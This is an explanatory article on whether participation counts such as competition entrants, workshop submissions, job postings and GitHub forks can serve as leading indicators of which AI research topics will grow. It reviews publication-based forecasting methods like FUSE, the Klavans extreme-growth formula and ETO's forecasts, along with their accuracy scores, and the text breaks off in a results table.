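# Participation counts as leading indicators of AI research direction

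## What are participation counts, and what makes one a leading indicator?

A participation count is the number of people, teams or projects that take part in something connected with a research topic. A research topic is a line of work to which one can assign papers, events and people, such as diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. Four participation counts are fairly easy to get for topics in artificial intelligence: competition entrants, workshop submissions, job postings, and forks, which are programmers' copies of public code. All four build up while much of the related research is still unpublished, so someone who follows them might be able to tell which topics are about to grow.

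*Early Detection of Research Trends* (Salatino, 2018), a doctoral thesis with funding from the publisher Springer Nature, lists funding bodies, companies, journal editors and researchers among those who want early warning of a trend. It explains that a publisher who recognises a trend early can be first with a special issue or journal on it. The usual way to detect trends is to count papers, but a topic is well under way by the time there are enough papers to count.

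### Who produces the counts

Competition organisers set a task, release data and rank the teams that submit solutions. Teams can only enter competitions that someone has organised, and at a conference a committee decides which ones run. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 16 for its 2026 meeting (NeurIPS, 2026). Its call for proposals lists each organiser's plan for attracting participants among the selection criteria, so a high participation count may reflect good publicity as well as interest in the topic.

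Workshop submissions are papers that authors send to a workshop, a one-day meeting attached to a conference where people discuss work in progress. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues ask proposers to explain "Why now?" They also keep workshop papers out of the conference proceedings, so authors can submit unfinished work and formally publish it later. Here too, the count depends on a committee's choices as well as researchers' interest. NeurIPS received 477 workshop proposals in 2026 and accepted 102.

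Employers post jobs year-round, on their own sites and on boards such as the NeurIPS careers site. A posting shows that an employer intends to hire, but the job is not yet filled, and whoever gets it may never publish on the topic.

GitHub is a website where programmers share code in project folders called repositories. A user who forks a repository gets a personal copy, often to change it or build on it. GitHub dates every fork, so an analyst can work out the total on any past day. In *GitScholar*, Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of about 444,000 repositories and more than 558,000 AI papers. They linked the two by searching each repository's README, the file that introduces the code, for mentions of papers, and recorded the date of every mention and fork. They argue that forks and similar actions reflect the practical interest of specialists, whereas reactions on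 a general social network come from a broad public.

### The order of events

Researchers usually work on a topic before it has a name. Salatino divides a topic's development into three stages. In the embryonic stage, researchers from several fields start working together without a label for the topic. In the early stage, the label exists and a small group uses it. In the recognised stage, the topic has many authors and many papers. The Semantic Web, an effort to make web data readable by machines, was embryonic until 2001 and had more than 1,500 papers a year by about 2005. Salatino suggests that new interdisciplinary workshops and a growing number of experts might be early signs of an embryonic topic, but offers this as intuition. The thesis instead tests the pace at which existing fields begin to collaborate.

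A recent AI topic probably develops in roughly this order. A group posts a paper with code, and other people fork the code. Employers who want to catch up advertise for staff. Researchers propose a workshop and perhaps a competition. Some entrants and workshop authors turn their results into full conference papers, which later papers cite.

The delays vary a great deal. Guandalino and colleagues found that GitHub activity added most to forecasts of a paper's citations one to two weeks after the paper appeared, when it had hardly any citations. Hiring must take months, though this is inferred from how recruitment works, not measured. Formal publication is also slow. In *TopVenues* (2026), a collection of papers from four computer-security conferences, the preprint (the version posted publicly, often before review) came out a median of 154 days before the conference, and for a tenth of the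 papers more than 442 days before. Those figures cover only the 29% of papers with a matching preprint. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined evaluations of language models, many of them clinical. It found that the models in preprints were on average 109 days younger than those in manuscripts that had just reached a journal, after adjustment for the year and for how the search found each paper. Journal review and production add to that delay. The preprints and journal articles are different papers, so the figure is only a rough guide to the delay for any one study.

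Citations are the last indicator to appear. Among the papers studied in *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023), 255 received a first citation within six months of publication and 463 in the six months after that. Early citations are also less informative than they look, because on average 56% of the citations to those 255 papers were self-citations.

The NeurIPS calendar for 2026, together with the timetable that NeurIPS recommends to competition organisers, puts real dates on the middle of the sequence.

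| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May | Deadline for main conference papers |
| 15 May | Deadline for competition proposals |
| 6 June | Deadline for workshop proposals |
| June | Competitions open |
| 29 August | Suggested deadline for workshop papers |
| 1 September | Careers site opens |
| 24 September | Decisions on main conference papers |
| End of October | Last date for competitions to finish |
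| 6–13 December | Conference, workshops and competition results |

Authors submit NeurIPS workshop papers almost four months after main conference papers, so the 2026 workshop submissions cannot be a leading indicator of the 2026 conference papers. They could be one for the 2027 papers. Competitions are similar. Teams compete from June to October, and organisers who want to publish an analysis through NeurIPS itself can submit it to a track of the 2027 conference.

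A count is also not much use to a forecaster if outsiders learn it late or never, even if the event it measures happens early. Anyone can look up forks as they accumulate. Workshop organisers know their submission total in late summer, but NeurIPS only requires them to report it if they propose the workshop again, and then only to the people judging the proposal.

The sequence also doesn't always hold. Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen (2011), in *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle*, tested an older and simpler version, in which a technology appears first in science journals, then in engineering papers, then in patents and finally in the news. They dated each stage by the first title or headline that mentioned the technology. Laser cladding, a way of coating metal, followed this order (1980, 1981, 1993, 2006). Blue light-emitting diodes reached the news in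 1983, five years before the first patent. Biodiesel appeared in science journals, engineering papers and the news in 1992, and in patents in 1995. Three cases are few, but the order held for the technology that grew most clearly out of science, and it may hold less often in AI, much of which grows out of products and public code.

### Leading, coincident and lagging

Economists have classified indicators by their timing for decades. The Conference Board's *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project* publishes three indexes of the American economy. The leading index has historically turned up or down before the economy as a whole, the coincident index at about the same time, and the lagging index generally afterwards. Lead time is the interval between a change in the indicator and the change it predicts. The OECD's *Composite Leading Indicators (CLI) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives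 a target lead time of six to nine months for the OECD's own indicators and notes that the actual lead varies.

Whether an indicator leads depends on what it is used to predict. Citations lag behind nearly everything, but workshop submissions in August, which lag behind that year's May conference papers, might lead those of the following May.

Two practices economists use with leading indicators also suit participation counts. The Conference Board requires a movement of significant size, duration and scope before it reads a turning point into the index, and it still regards "false signals" as inevitable. The OECD removes the long-run trend from both its main indicator and the economic series it compares with that indicator. Without that step, almost any two growing series would seem to move together.

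### Why share matters more than raw numbers

AI research is growing. While building an early-warning rule for new topics in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted the main-track papers that five leading conferences accepted (ACL for language, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning). The total rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025.

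Over the same years papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, rose from 138 to 1,202. That is nearly nine times as many, and on its own it looks like a boom. But the five conferences together accepted about eight times as many papers, so the comparison that counts is the topic's share, meaning its papers divided by all papers in the same year:

- 2017: 138 / 2,445 = 5.6%
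- 2025: 1,202 / 19,800 = 6.1%

Reinforcement learning's share of papers stayed roughly constant while the field grew by about 30% a year. Papers on diffusion models, by contrast, rose from about 128 in 2022 (1.5% of that year's total) to 2,101 in 2025 (10.6%).

Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, measure growth by share for the same reason, and compare it to a company's market share. They also use share because publication databases keep adding material, which raises raw counts.

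The argument applies equally to participation. If workshop submissions on a topic rise from 200 to 300 in a year while submissions to all workshops rise from 10,000 to 15,000, the topic's share stays at 2%. Share is a less reliable measure for competitions because, with only 16 in a year, a topic can go from no entrants to a sizeable share of the total when the committee accepts a single proposal.

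A topic's share still depends on what is counted under its name. The 1,202 reinforcement learning papers include work on deep, offline and multi-agent reinforcement learning, while the label "reinforcement learning" alone covers only about 595 of them. Shares also always add up to 100%, so one very large topic can push down the shares of others that are not declining.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose an analyst uses a count to flag topics expected to grow strongly, then checks some years later. Flagged topics that grew strongly are correct flags (true positives, TP), flagged topics that didn't are false alarms (false positives, FP), and unflagged topics that did are misses (false negatives, FN). Four measures follow.

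- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all topics: the fraction of candidate topics that grew strongly, whatever anyone had predicted.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP): of the topics with a flag, the fraction that grew.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN): of the topics that grew, the fraction that had a flag.
- Critical success index = TP / (TP + FP + FN): correct flags as a fraction of all flags and misses together.

The critical success index comes from weather forecasting. According to Klavans and colleagues, state-of-the-art forecasts of major storms three days ahead miss about half of the storms, and about one warning in three is right. If there are 20 storms, forecasters catch 10, miss 10, and issue 30 warnings, 20 of them false alarms. The index is 10 catches / (10 catches + 20 false alarms + 10 misses), or 25%. Klavans and colleagues adopted 25% as the pass mark for predicting strong growth in research three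 years ahead.

The critical success index is a more forgiving standard than it may sound, and a better one than the percentage of correct calls. If 10 topics in 100 are going to grow, an analyst who never flags anything is right 90% of the time but finds none of the 10. That analyst's index is zero, because the index leaves out topics that were not flagged and did not grow. An analyst who flags all 100 gets perfect recall, a precision of 10% and an index of 10%, which is the base rate. A score of 25% is therefore respectable where one topic in ten grows, but where one in four does, it is no better than flagging every topic.

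### What a participation count has to do

To serve as a leading indicator, a participation count must change before the papers it is supposed to predict come out, and it must be public early enough for someone to act on it.

To be a leading indicator, a participation count must also improve on a baseline, a simple forecast that uses no participation data. The natural baseline for a topic is a trend line that extends the recent growth in its papers. Forks and papers both increase in a topic that is already growing quickly, so showing that they rise together is weak evidence that forks help predict papers. The test is whether adding forks makes the forecast more accurate. Guandalino and colleagues ran this type of test on individual papers, measuring how much GitHub activity improved forecasts from academic data. Their simplest baseline used a paper's age and its citations so far. They were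 predicting the citations of single papers, though, and a count that can identify a successful paper may not identify a growing topic.

Finally, the count must succeed on topics that the analyst did not pick in hindsight. An analyst who starts from diffusion models can easily look back and find a surge of activity before the papers came, but will overlook the false alarms, which are topics that surged and then went nowhere. An out-of-sample test guards against this because the analyst fixes the method and its thresholds on one set of data and scores them on another. Guandalino and colleagues trained their models on papers from March 2021 to March 2023, tuned them on the following three months, and tested them on papers from June 2024 to June 2025. They left the year in between empty because a paper's one-year citation count is only known a year after publication. Without the gap, the models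 would have learned from citation counts that no forecaster could have had when the test period began.

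## How well do publication records predict which research topics will grow?

Forecasters can already use a topic's published papers to predict its growth, so participation counts have to predict growth at least as well as papers do. The largest tests of forecasts made from papers cover all of science, with AI as a small part.

Publication records predict a topic's future size well, but it is far harder to use them to pick out the few topics that are about to grow much faster than the rest, which planners usually want to know about. *Maximum Value Matters* (2017) used 17 features of a topic, including features of its papers, authors and venues, to predict its size five years later. The predictions reached an R² of 0.99, meaning they accounted for 99% of the variation in size between topics. Much of that success probably comes from big topics staying big. A forecaster who knows that one topic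 has 10,000 papers and another has 50 can rank them correctly for years ahead without knowing whether either is growing.

### FUSE and its 25% target

From 2011 to 2017, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). IARPA wanted to use papers and patents in English and Chinese to get two to five years' warning of emerging technical areas.

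Dewey Murdick, the first manager of FUSE, later worked with Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack on the 2020 paper about predicting strong growth. Klavans and colleagues recall that the hardest part of FUSE was deciding how to score a forecast. The programme tried ranking groups of documents by how new they looked and comparing the ranking with expert opinion. It also tried ranking technical terms and checking how often people used them later. Small counts produced wild growth rates, results depended heavily on the cutoff for "emerging", and information from the future leaked into the training data. The score also had to make sense to the analysts who would use the system. FUSE eventually adopted the comparison with storm forecasts and therefore set a target of 25% for the critical success index.

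*Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026) reports that no FUSE team fully met the programme's accuracy requirements before the programme ended. The first method to reach the target in most fields came three years later.

### Drawing the map

Klavans and colleagues first divided science into research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another heavily. They used an algorithm to sort tens of millions of papers from Scopus, a commercial database, into about 100,000 clusters. They were following the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's idea of a research community. Kuhn had suggested finding communities through attendance at special conferences and the circulation of drafts, as well as through citations, but Klavans and colleagues used only citations.

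One map groups papers published up to 2012 into 91,726 clusters, and another groups papers published up to 2018 into 104,677. Each newer paper was then added to the cluster it cited most often. The 2012 map is therefore better for testing forecasts from 2013 and 2014, because nothing published after the forecast influenced how the papers were grouped. The 2018 map also covers those years, but its clusters for them reflect later citations.

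### The extreme growth rule

A cluster has extreme growth ("exceptional" in the paper) if its share of all papers rises by more than 8% a year from its peak year to three years after the forecast. The peak year is the year, up to the forecast, when the cluster's share was highest.

Annual growth = (share in target year / share in peak year)^(1 / years between them) − 1

To qualify, a cluster that is at its peak when the analyst makes the forecast must increase its share by 26% in three years (1.08³ = 1.26). If it peaked two years before the forecast, its share must end up 47% above the peak, because the growth is measured over five years. This rule keeps analysts from counting a recovery as rapid growth. Klavans and colleagues give the example of a cluster that grew by 14.8% a year in the three years after the forecast but didn't qualify. It had lost about a tenth of its share in the two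 years before the forecast, so its growth from the peak was only 6.3% a year.

The 8% threshold comes from business, where analysts of company portfolios have long treated 10% annual growth as a sign of a promising market. The total number of papers grows by roughly 2% a year, so 8% growth in share is about 10% growth in papers. Klavans and colleagues also excluded clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year, in part because a cluster with five papers needs to reach only seven to pass the threshold.

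### From ten indicators to four

They tested ten indicators. Four described the cluster's stage of life, three its standing in leading journals, and three its size (the number of articles, reviews and references). They used probit analysis, a form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, and added indicators one at a time, beginning with the strongest and stopping when the next one made little difference. Four indicators remained:

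- Stage: 1 / (years since the peak + 1). A cluster at its peak gets 1, and one that peaked a year ago gets 0.5.
- Youth of papers: the average of 1 / (age + 1) for the cluster's papers from the past ten years.
- Change in references: how much more recent the references in this year's papers are than the cluster's ten-year average. A jump suggests that an old cluster has found something new to build on.
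- Top journals: the number of papers that year in the 250 journals with the highest citation scores.

Each indicator is then expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below the average cluster, and the formula adds them up:

Score = 0.473 × youth of papers + 0.292 × stage + 0.113 × top journals + 0.100 × change in references

In 2014, the cluster of papers on software-defined networks, which are computer networks run by central software, had the highest score in computing, at 3.80. Its values were 5.03 for youth of papers, 3.47 for stage, 3.12 for top journals and 0.54 for change in references. These added 2.379, 1.013, 0.353 and 0.054 to the score, respectively, so more than 60% of it came from the youth of the papers.

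The size indicators added almost nothing once the formula included stage and the other retained indicators, as Klavans and colleagues had expected. This matters for participation counts because the number of articles is also a count of activity. If counts of competition entrants behave like counts of articles, which nobody has shown, the total will be a weak predictor of future growth. An analyst would then do better to check whether the total is at a new high or how many of the entrants are new to the topic.

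### How accurate the forecasts were

Of the 27,302 clusters in the 2012 map with at least 20 papers in 2013, only 1,177 (4.3%) went on to have extreme growth. A cluster's stage, meaning how long ago it peaked, predicts this surprisingly well on its own. Extreme growth occurred in 17.9% of clusters that were at their peak in 2013, 6.7% of those that had peaked a year earlier, and only four of the 13,150 that had peaked more than five years earlier.

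A baseline rule that flagged every cluster at its peak would have caught 967 of the 1,177, with 4,430 false alarms, for a critical success index of 17%. The four-indicator formula scored above 25% for the same year. The extra indicators help, but a rule that needs only annual paper counts achieves a good part of that score.

Results varied a lot between fields. For forecasts made in 2014 on the 2012 map, six of the nine broad fields met the FUSE target. Computing was among the best, with a precision of 42.9%, against a base rate of 5.3%, and a recall of 64.5%. Those percentages imply about 111 correct flags, 148 false ones and 61 misses, so the critical success index was about 35%. The weakest field, which covered politics, law, economics and management, had a precision of 19.7%. Klavans and colleagues suggest that the popular media and the internet might give earlier signals there. When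 they included clusters with fewer than 20 papers, neither map reached 25% in any year.

The scores are probably a little too high. Klavans and colleagues flagged one and a half times as many clusters as turned out to have extreme growth, but a real forecaster would have to guess how many to flag. They also fitted the weights to forecasts from 2013 and 2014 and then scored forecasts from 2014, so the weights weren't tested out of sample. This second problem is likely to be small, because a formula with four weights can't overfit much to about 160,000 observations, and weights fitted to other years were broadly similar.

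The formula was most accurate for the clusters it ranked highest. These are the ten computing clusters with the highest scores in 2014, in order of score, with the growth that followed.

| Cluster | Annual growth in share, 2014–2017 |
|---|---|
| Software-defined networks | 45.9% |
| Direct communication between devices | 27.8% |
| Mobile security and malware | 11.2% |
| Detecting events from Twitter | 9.3% |
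| Nature-inspired optimisation | 17.9% |
| Computation offloading (moving work to other machines) | 34.6% |
| Monitoring the power use of appliances | 4.4% |
| Energy efficiency of cellular networks | −1.0% |
| Wireless charging of electric vehicles | 20.2% |
| Internet of things | 54.8% |

Eight of the ten clusters passed the 8% threshold. The internet of things grew fastest but ranked tenth, because the formula estimates only how likely extreme growth is, not how fast it will be. All ten clusters were already at their peak share in 2014. The formula was therefore good at identifying which booms would continue, but this test gives no evidence that it can predict a boom before it starts.

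### The ten forecasts from 2018

Klavans and colleagues then used the 2018 map to publish forecasts that nobody could check yet. They listed the top ten clusters in the part of computing that covers computer vision and language.

| Cluster | Papers in 2018 | Most active institution |
|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial networks (two networks trained against each other, often to make images) | 964 | Alphabet |
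| Intelligent fault diagnosis (finding faults in machinery) | 142 | Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Convolutional neural networks (widely used for images) | 4,238 | Tsinghua University |
| Semantic image segmentation (labelling each pixel) | 1,038 | University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Deep computational models | 58 | Dalian University |
| Image captioning | 615 | Microsoft |
| Hate speech detection | 105 | Polytechnic University of Valencia |
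| ReLU networks (neural networks with a simple kind of unit) | 62 | Alphabet |
| Few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) | 53 | Alphabet |
| Word embedding (representing words as lists of numbers) | 1,831 | Tsinghua University |

They planned to score the list after adding data through 2021, but no result for the ten seems to have been published. The later evidence is indirect. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) applied nearly the same formula to a larger collection of papers in 2020. Clusters on generative adversarial networks, hate speech detection and word embeddings across languages again ranked near the top in their parts of AI. A cluster needs young papers and a recent peak to score that highly, so these three topics probably kept growing for at least part of the period.

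Generative adversarial networks also show why such forecasts are hard to score. Murdick and Klavans describe a 2018 community, on a different map, that used these networks for image editing. By 2021 it had split into communities on video inpainting (filling in missing parts of a video), biometric security, video compression, and ways of steering the networks' output. After a split like that, the work may continue to grow while the original cluster shrinks, so a forecast could be wrong about the cluster but right about the topic.

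### The forecasts in use

Rahkovsky and colleagues, including Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, built their version for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) then put the forecasts on a public website, the *Map of Science*, where users can now filter over 91,000 clusters by predicted growth.

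The formula was less accurate on the new data. Rahkovsky and colleagues merged four databases, including a large Chinese one, and found fewer citation links between papers than in Scopus. That made the clusters less distinct and their growth harder to predict. They kept the 2020 weights without refitting them, and replaced the change in references with a measure of how recent the citations were. When they tested the formula on three past periods between 2014 and 2019, the average critical success index was 17%, with little variation between differently seeded maps. For AI clusters alone, the average was 19%, with a range of 8% to 43%. The formula had therefore missed the FUSE target before the website began to use it.

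The four-variable model did worse later. According to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, only about 10% of the clusters it flagged went on to have extreme growth. The critical success index can't exceed this precision, so it was also at most about 10%. ETO puts the base rate of extreme growth at under 9%. If the true rate is close to 9%, the model was hardly better than choosing clusters at random, and if it is closer to the 4% that Klavans and colleagues found, the model was two or three times better. CSET had earlier counted 4,187 clusters with a forecast of extreme growth. At 10% precision, about 420 of those forecasts would have been right.

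Some of the drop from 43% in computing to 10% overall comes from comparing one strong field with all of science. The sparser citations and the borrowed weights probably account for more of it, and the pandemic's disruption of publishing worldwide may have contributed too.

CSET's analysts don't rely on the forecasts alone. Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) wrote in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* that data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions. To find research relevant to the US Department of Defense, they began with 34,387 clusters containing papers by the department or its affiliates. They narrowed these to at most 20, using criteria such as recent growth and how often other clusters cited the work, and gave the list to experts to discuss. The experts judged what each cluster was about mostly from its main papers.

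### A neural network with 141 features

ETO replaced the four-variable formula with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, including past trends in paper counts, the proportions of preprints and review articles, the number of international collaborations, and the cluster's age. ETO trained the network on forecasts for every year from 2015 to 2022, with data going back to 2000. Because few clusters have extreme growth, ETO repeated the ones that do in the training data. Otherwise the network could have scored well by never predicting extreme growth.

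On test data, ETO saw "huge gains in predictive power" over the old approach. But even a large gain might leave many false alarms. For example, tripling a precision of 10% would give 30%, still short of the one correct warning in three that FUSE wanted.

ETO's data split may also overstate the network's accuracy. ETO trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%, so no cluster was used for training in one year and testing in another. But the training and test clusters cover the same years. Suppose interest in language models lifted 50 related clusters between 2022 and 2025. About 40 of them would be in the training data, and the network could learn from these which features went with growth in that period. The other ten would then be fairly easy to predict. A forecaster working in 2022 would not have known the outcome for any of the 50.

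Splitting the data by year would be a stricter test. ETO could train the network only on forecasts from 2015 to 2019, whose outcomes were known by 2022, and test it on forecasts made in 2022. Guandalino and colleagues took the same precaution when they left a one-year gap between their training and test papers. Splitting by year would leave less training data, and many of the outcomes would fall in the pandemic, so the score might be unfairly low.

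The clusters are another source of hindsight. ETO last redrew its research clusters in 2025, according to their *Documentation*, and describes them as a snapshot that users cannot track historically. If the network learned from this version, the clusters for 2015 depend on papers and citations from the following ten years. The algorithm also merges clusters with fewer than 50 articles into neighbouring ones, so a small topic from 2015 is more likely to have its own cluster if it later grew than if it died out.

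It's hard to tell how much building the map with later citations affects the forecasts. Klavans and colleagues estimated that later citations would move less than 1% of papers to a different cluster each year. Their 2014 forecasts for computing had a precision of 48.2% on the map with hindsight and 42.9% on the older map, but the map with hindsight also used a better algorithm. Hindsight seemed to make the results worse among the ten highest-scoring computing clusters, where six had extreme growth, compared with eight on the older map. Two of the failures were clusters of loosely related papers with no clear theme.

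The network's current forecasts will be a fairer test. For the July 2026 update, ETO used data through the end of 2025 to predict growth in 2026, 2027 and 2028, so nobody can fully score these forecasts until 2029.

### Better clusters and a longer horizon

Klavans and Boyack had meanwhile improved their own method. *An improved practical approach to forecasting exceptional growth in research* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) forecasts growth over four years as well as three. At 8% a year, a cluster at its peak has to increase its share by 36% in four years. Boyack and Klavans released data on 20,747 clusters, with 81 indicators for each and 2016 as the forecast year.

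Murdick and Klavans report that the improved method met the FUSE accuracy benchmarks in most fields of science. They credit most of the gain to better clusters and less to better indicators. This matters for testing participation counts, because an analyst must first assign each competition or workshop to a topic, and poor assignments could hide a real signal.

Klavans and colleagues think three to four years is about the right range for forecasts based on papers. Beyond five years, the clusters of papers change too much. Under two years, publishing delays make forecasting harder, because many of the papers that will appear are already written or under review. Participation counts would have the most room to help with forecasts of less than two years.

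### Researchers who come and go

Klavans and colleagues thought their choice of indicators was perhaps the biggest flaw in their study. When a cluster stops growing, more researchers are leaving it than joining, and none of their indicators could warn of a mass entry or exit. For example, in 2004 researchers found a practical way to make graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon. Many people then moved to it from related work on carbon nanotubes and other materials, and several of the clusters they left began to shrink.

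Murdick and Klavans have since added two features to their model, the rate at which authors leave a cluster and the total number of authors. The model now predicts citations per paper, so its results don't show whether these features would improve growth forecasts. It accounts for 67% of the variation between clusters on a 2018 map and 73% on a 2021 map, which they say is too imprecise to forecast individual breakthroughs.

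Author data in publication records come from published papers, so they lag behind changes in who is working on a topic. Someone who leaves a topic may have papers on it coming out for another year, and someone who joins doesn't appear until their first paper is published. Competition entrants and workshop authors can be counted sooner, but finding out whether they stay on the topic long enough to publish requires data on those same people.

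## How have forecasts of AI topics fared against what happened?

Few researchers have forecast AI topics specifically, and the early forecasters did not score their predictions. Eger, Li and colleagues (2019) collected about 17,000 papers on machine learning and language processing from June 2017 to December 2018. They compared each paper's citations with those of papers posted within ten days of it, and one team member sorted the top 100 in each field by topic. Text generation led in language processing, and reinforcement learning and adversarial methods (ways to fool neural networks or protect them) led in machine learning. The team predicted by extrapolation that these topics would stay at the top.

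Later counts partly support these forecasts. At the five leading conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, language models became the largest topic by 2025, and reinforcement learning kept its share. Eger and colleagues had treated machine translation as part of text generation, but machine translation papers at the language conference ACL peaked at 64 in 2019 and have hardly grown since 2022. "Text generation" was so broad that the forecast could come true whichever part of it grew.

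### Four warning signs

Khanbayov and Kurban used a rule that anyone can score. They took 80,814 main-track papers from 2017 to 2025 and used software to pick out key phrases from titles and authors' keywords, which served as topics. In their terms, a topic "explodes" if its best year in the three after the forecast has at least three times as many papers as the forecast year. They flag a topic as likely to explode if it meets four criteria:

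- Recency: it first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- Acceleration: its papers multiplied by at least 2.5 in one of the past two years.
- Spread: it appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- Size: it has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They applied the criteria to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, then checked which ones exploded between 2023 and 2025.

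| | Exploded | Did not explode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The scores follow from the table:

- Precision = 19 / (19 + 52) = 27%
- Recall = 19 / (19 + 11) = 63%
- Base rate = (19 + 11) / 223 = 13.5%
- Critical success index = 19 / (19 + 52 + 11) = 23%

Picking 71 of the 223 topics at random would have caught nine or ten of the 30 explosions on average, so the criteria caught roughly twice as many as chance. The critical success index is just below the 25% target that the FUSE programme set for its forecasts. However, the base rate here is about three times the 4.3% that Klavans and colleagues found across all of science, which makes a given score easier to reach.

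The criteria look poor when judged by the percentage of correct calls, a measure that favours forecasters who never flag anything. They were right for 160 of the 223 topics (72%), while always answering "no" would have been right for 193 (87%).

Many of the false alarms were topics that grew quickly until 2022 and then levelled off. They included federated learning, in which several organisations train a model without pooling their data, and contrastive learning, in which a model learns by comparing similar and dissimilar examples. The misses included interpretability and generative models, which failed the recency criterion because both appeared in the data before 2020. The number of papers on generative models later grew 4.8-fold. The criteria therefore can't detect an old topic that starts growing quickly again. Klavans and colleagues had included the change in references in their formula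 to catch such topics.

Khanbayov and Kurban compared their results with the base rate but not with a simple baseline, such as flagging the topics that grew fastest in the previous year. It is therefore unclear whether the other three criteria make the forecasts more accurate than recent growth alone would.

### How demanding was the test?

Khanbayov and Kurban's result depends on the growth of the field, although they chose a relative threshold to avoid this. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, 2.27 times as many. A topic with 40 papers in 2022 would have had about 91 in 2025 if its share had stayed the same, and would have needed only 29 more to count as an explosion. To triple its papers by 2025, a topic had to increase its share by a factor of 3 / 2.27 = 1.32, or about 10% a year.

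The threshold also varied with the year a topic peaked. The conferences had grown much less by 2023, so a topic had to multiply its share by 2.2 to triple by then. Scoring by share could also change which flags count as false alarms. Federated learning peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 level, and if that peak came in 2025, its share had risen by about 10%.

Khanbayov and Kurban also chose their criteria knowing what several of the surges in the test period looked like. They set the thresholds using only data from 2017 to 2021, but they got the idea for the criteria from five past surges: transformers (the network design behind modern language models), diffusion models, large language models, and two ways of building 3D scenes from images, neural radiance fields and 3D Gaussian splatting. Large language models and diffusion models grew mostly in the test years, and 3D Gaussian splatting only became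 a topic at the vision conference CVPR in 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that they tuned the criteria on these cases and that agreement with those cases is not a success rate.

The test still has some value because most of the 223 topics did not influence the choice of criteria. But it covers only one forecast year, which was followed by the biggest boom in the data, and the scores are probably somewhat too high.

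The topic labels are another source of error. Khanbayov and Kurban's ranking of the top 20 topics lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately, and also separates the singular and plural of "diffusion model". If the 223 topics include such pairs, one surge could count as two correct flags.

### The topics flagged for 2026 to 2028

In the 2025 data, 126 topics met all four criteria. If precision stays at 27%, about 34 of them will triple by 2028. Khanbayov and Kurban highlighted ten that had grown especially fast.

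| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal language models (which also handle images or sound) | 12 | 67 |
| Reasoning (working through steps before answering) | 47 | 216 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (looking up documents before answering) | 22 | 97 |
| Agents (models that carry out tasks with many steps) | 12 | 51 |
| Video generation | 20 | 84 |
| World models (which predict how an environment will change) | 10 | 40 |
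| Flow matching (a relative of diffusion models) | 30 | 118 |
| State space models (an alternative to transformers) | 11 | 42 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how networks compute their answers) | 27 | 100 |
| Scaling laws (how performance changes with size) | 19 | 63 |

Some of these forecasts will be hard to score. Khanbayov and Kurban expect that reasoning could reach 500 or more papers a year by 2026 or 2027. That is 2.3 times the 2025 figure, so the forecast could come true without the topic exploding by their definition. Work on agents is split among four overlapping labels ("agent", "agents", "llm agents" and "multi-agent system") that together had more than 150 papers in 2025. How the scorer merges these labels may determine whether agents count as one success, several or none.

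*NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), a conference report for the computing company Nebius, already gives the 2026 totals for three of the five conferences.

| Conference | Papers in 2025 | Papers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 5,286 | 7,896 |
| ICML | 3,402 | 6,352 |
| ICLR | 3,703 | 5,355 |
| Total | 12,391 | 19,603 |

These figures aren't broken down by topic, so they can't confirm or refute any of the flags. But they do show that the tripling rule is becoming easier to meet. The three conferences grew by 58% in a single year, and if they grow by 38% in each of the next two, a topic that only keeps its share of papers will have tripled by 2028. A fairer test would be whether each topic's share rises. Reasoning's share, for example, was 1.1% in 2025 (216 of the 19,800 papers at the five conferences).

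### Forecasting changes in share

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a topic's growth by its share of papers. Its public benchmark sorts about 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025 into 202 topics. The forecaster gets the papers posted through September 2024 and must predict how much each topic's share will change from the first year to the second.

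They scored forecasts in two ways. Correlation measures whether the topics with higher forecasts were the ones that gained more share, whatever the size of the forecasts. R² also penalises forecasts of the wrong size:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences between each actual change and the average change)

An R² of 1 means every forecast was exactly right. A forecaster who predicted the true average change for every topic would score 0, and anyone less accurate would score below 0. Suppose the shares of three topics change by +1, 0 and −1 percentage points, and an analyst predicted +4, 0 and −4. The correlation is 1, but the squared errors add up to 18 and the squared differences between the actual changes and their average add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 18/2 = −8.

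| Forecast | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Author momentum (earlier papers) | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Author momentum (h-index) | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Citation momentum | 0.61 | −2.37 |

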